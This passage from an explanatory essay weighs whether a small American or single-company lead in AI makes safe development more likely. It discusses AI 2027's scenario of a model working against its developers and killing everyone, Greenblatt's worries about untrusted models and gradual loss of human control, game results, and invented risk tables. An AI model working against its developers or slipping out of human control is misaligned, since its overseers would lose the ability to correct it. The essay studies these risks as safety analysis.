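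The fall from 75% to 40% comes from a rule that binds every American company, so it is very weak evidence about the effect of one company's lead. The AI Futures Project also offers the percentages only as an example. They differ from Greenblatt's 20% because the researchers made different assumptions about how dangerous AI is. None of these researchers believes that a three-month lead for Anthropic is safer than national regulation, even though a direct comparison of the numbers might suggest it.

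The example depends on the United States' lead over China, not on one developer's lead over the others. The AI Futures Project puts the current gap at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because China would have nothing new to distil or copy.

The regime also needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies, and a government that doesn't use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. The government also couldn't count on companies to do this work voluntarily. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* disputes the assumption that companies will either produce convincing safety cases for AI that could threaten humanity's existence or behave very differently if they can't.

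### AI 2027 and Intelligence Rising

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes in detail how an AI developer might use a small lead. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find evidence that its newest model is working against them. In one branch, the company keeps going and AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain restricts the model and then shuts it down. It brings in outside alignment researchers, returns to an older model and trains new ones whose reasoning people can read.

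A two-month lead wouldn't be long enough for all this work, so the US government intervenes. It uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to transfer most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain. That raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from about 20% to 50%. OpenBrain can then be more careful without falling behind China, mainly because the government has removed its domestic competitors and given it their chips.

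The good outcome also requires OpenBrain to notice the problem in time, and the older model to be safe enough to build on. Making models' reasoning readable has to solve most of the alignment problem within months. China's misaligned AI has to accept a bargain with the American one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues warned that the branch makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. If any of these assumptions failed, OpenBrain could use its lead as planned and still lose control.

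That outcome isn't entirely good either, because a small group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In AI 2040, a later account of what they thought should happen, Kokotajlo's team chose a verified deal between the United States and China. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. The team evidently preferred an agreement to an American lead, although they have no more proof that an agreement would work than that a lead would.

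In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, different people play the governments and companies, so no single group decides how everybody behaves, as the writers of a scenario do. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years, based on the experience of the people who ran them. They found that races made the simulated world less stable, that theft and hacking mattered a great deal, and that a sudden crisis could change the direction of a game. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete.

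This is some evidence against relying on a leader alone to make the world safe. The players had to respond to one another, and many apparently found that their own plans weren't enough. But the designers decided how dangerous AI was in the game and what cooperation could achieve, so the results partly reflect their beliefs. The players also had no real company or country to lose. The games can show which problems people overlook until somebody else exploits them, but we can't estimate from 43 games how often a real leader would slow down or how often that would prevent a disaster.

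### Why the estimates differ

The experts mostly agree that more time would help, but many of them work together. Greenblatt helped write AI 2040, and Marsh has worked closely with the AI Futures Project. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The range of their estimates is more informative, because it shows which beliefs matter most.

The biggest disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Greenblatt thinks Amodei relies too much on how current models behave, and that very different systems could soon replace them. This disagreement greatly affects the value of a lead, as an invented example shows. An optimist and a pessimist each estimate how much extra time a developer will need to make its AI safe. The table gives the chance that the developer won't have enough time.

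| | No lead | Three-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 85% | 70% |

A three-month lead halves the risk for the optimist but hardly changes it for the pessimist. A two-year lead reduces it much further for both. The people most worried about AI may therefore see the least value in the leads companies actually have, and so the greatest need for an agreement that would provide years of extra time.

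They also disagree about how far AI can speed up safety work. Suppose making a model safe would take people a year, and AI could do nine months of that work ten times as fast, but people would still need three months to check the results. The total would be 3.9 months, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below three. If the checking took only two weeks, the whole job would take less than two months, and a three-month lead would be more than enough.

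Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the limit on safety research in many cases. They doubt that a company could get more safety research out of smarter but untrusted models, because it would have to hold the models back until people had understood the work. Carlsmith is hopeful about automated alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that the AIs doing it will need time too. The same automation would speed up capability research. Greenblatt notes that when AI does all the research, even cutting the computing power for capability research to a fifth or a tenth may not gain much calendar time.

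A lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. Greenblatt's lowest estimate assumes that Anthropic would use its two or three years well, and the plan he wrote with Larsen assumes a company willing to make large sacrifices. But Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to push capabilities past the point where they should stop, and then to hand over control to AI gradually, without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow what the AI is doing.

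Suppose a long lead would cut the risk from 40% to 10% if the company used it well, and would do nothing otherwise. If the company has a 50% chance of using it well, the expected risk is 25%. If the chance is only 20%, the expected risk is 34%, so the lead cuts the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 30, even before accounting for how competitors would react.
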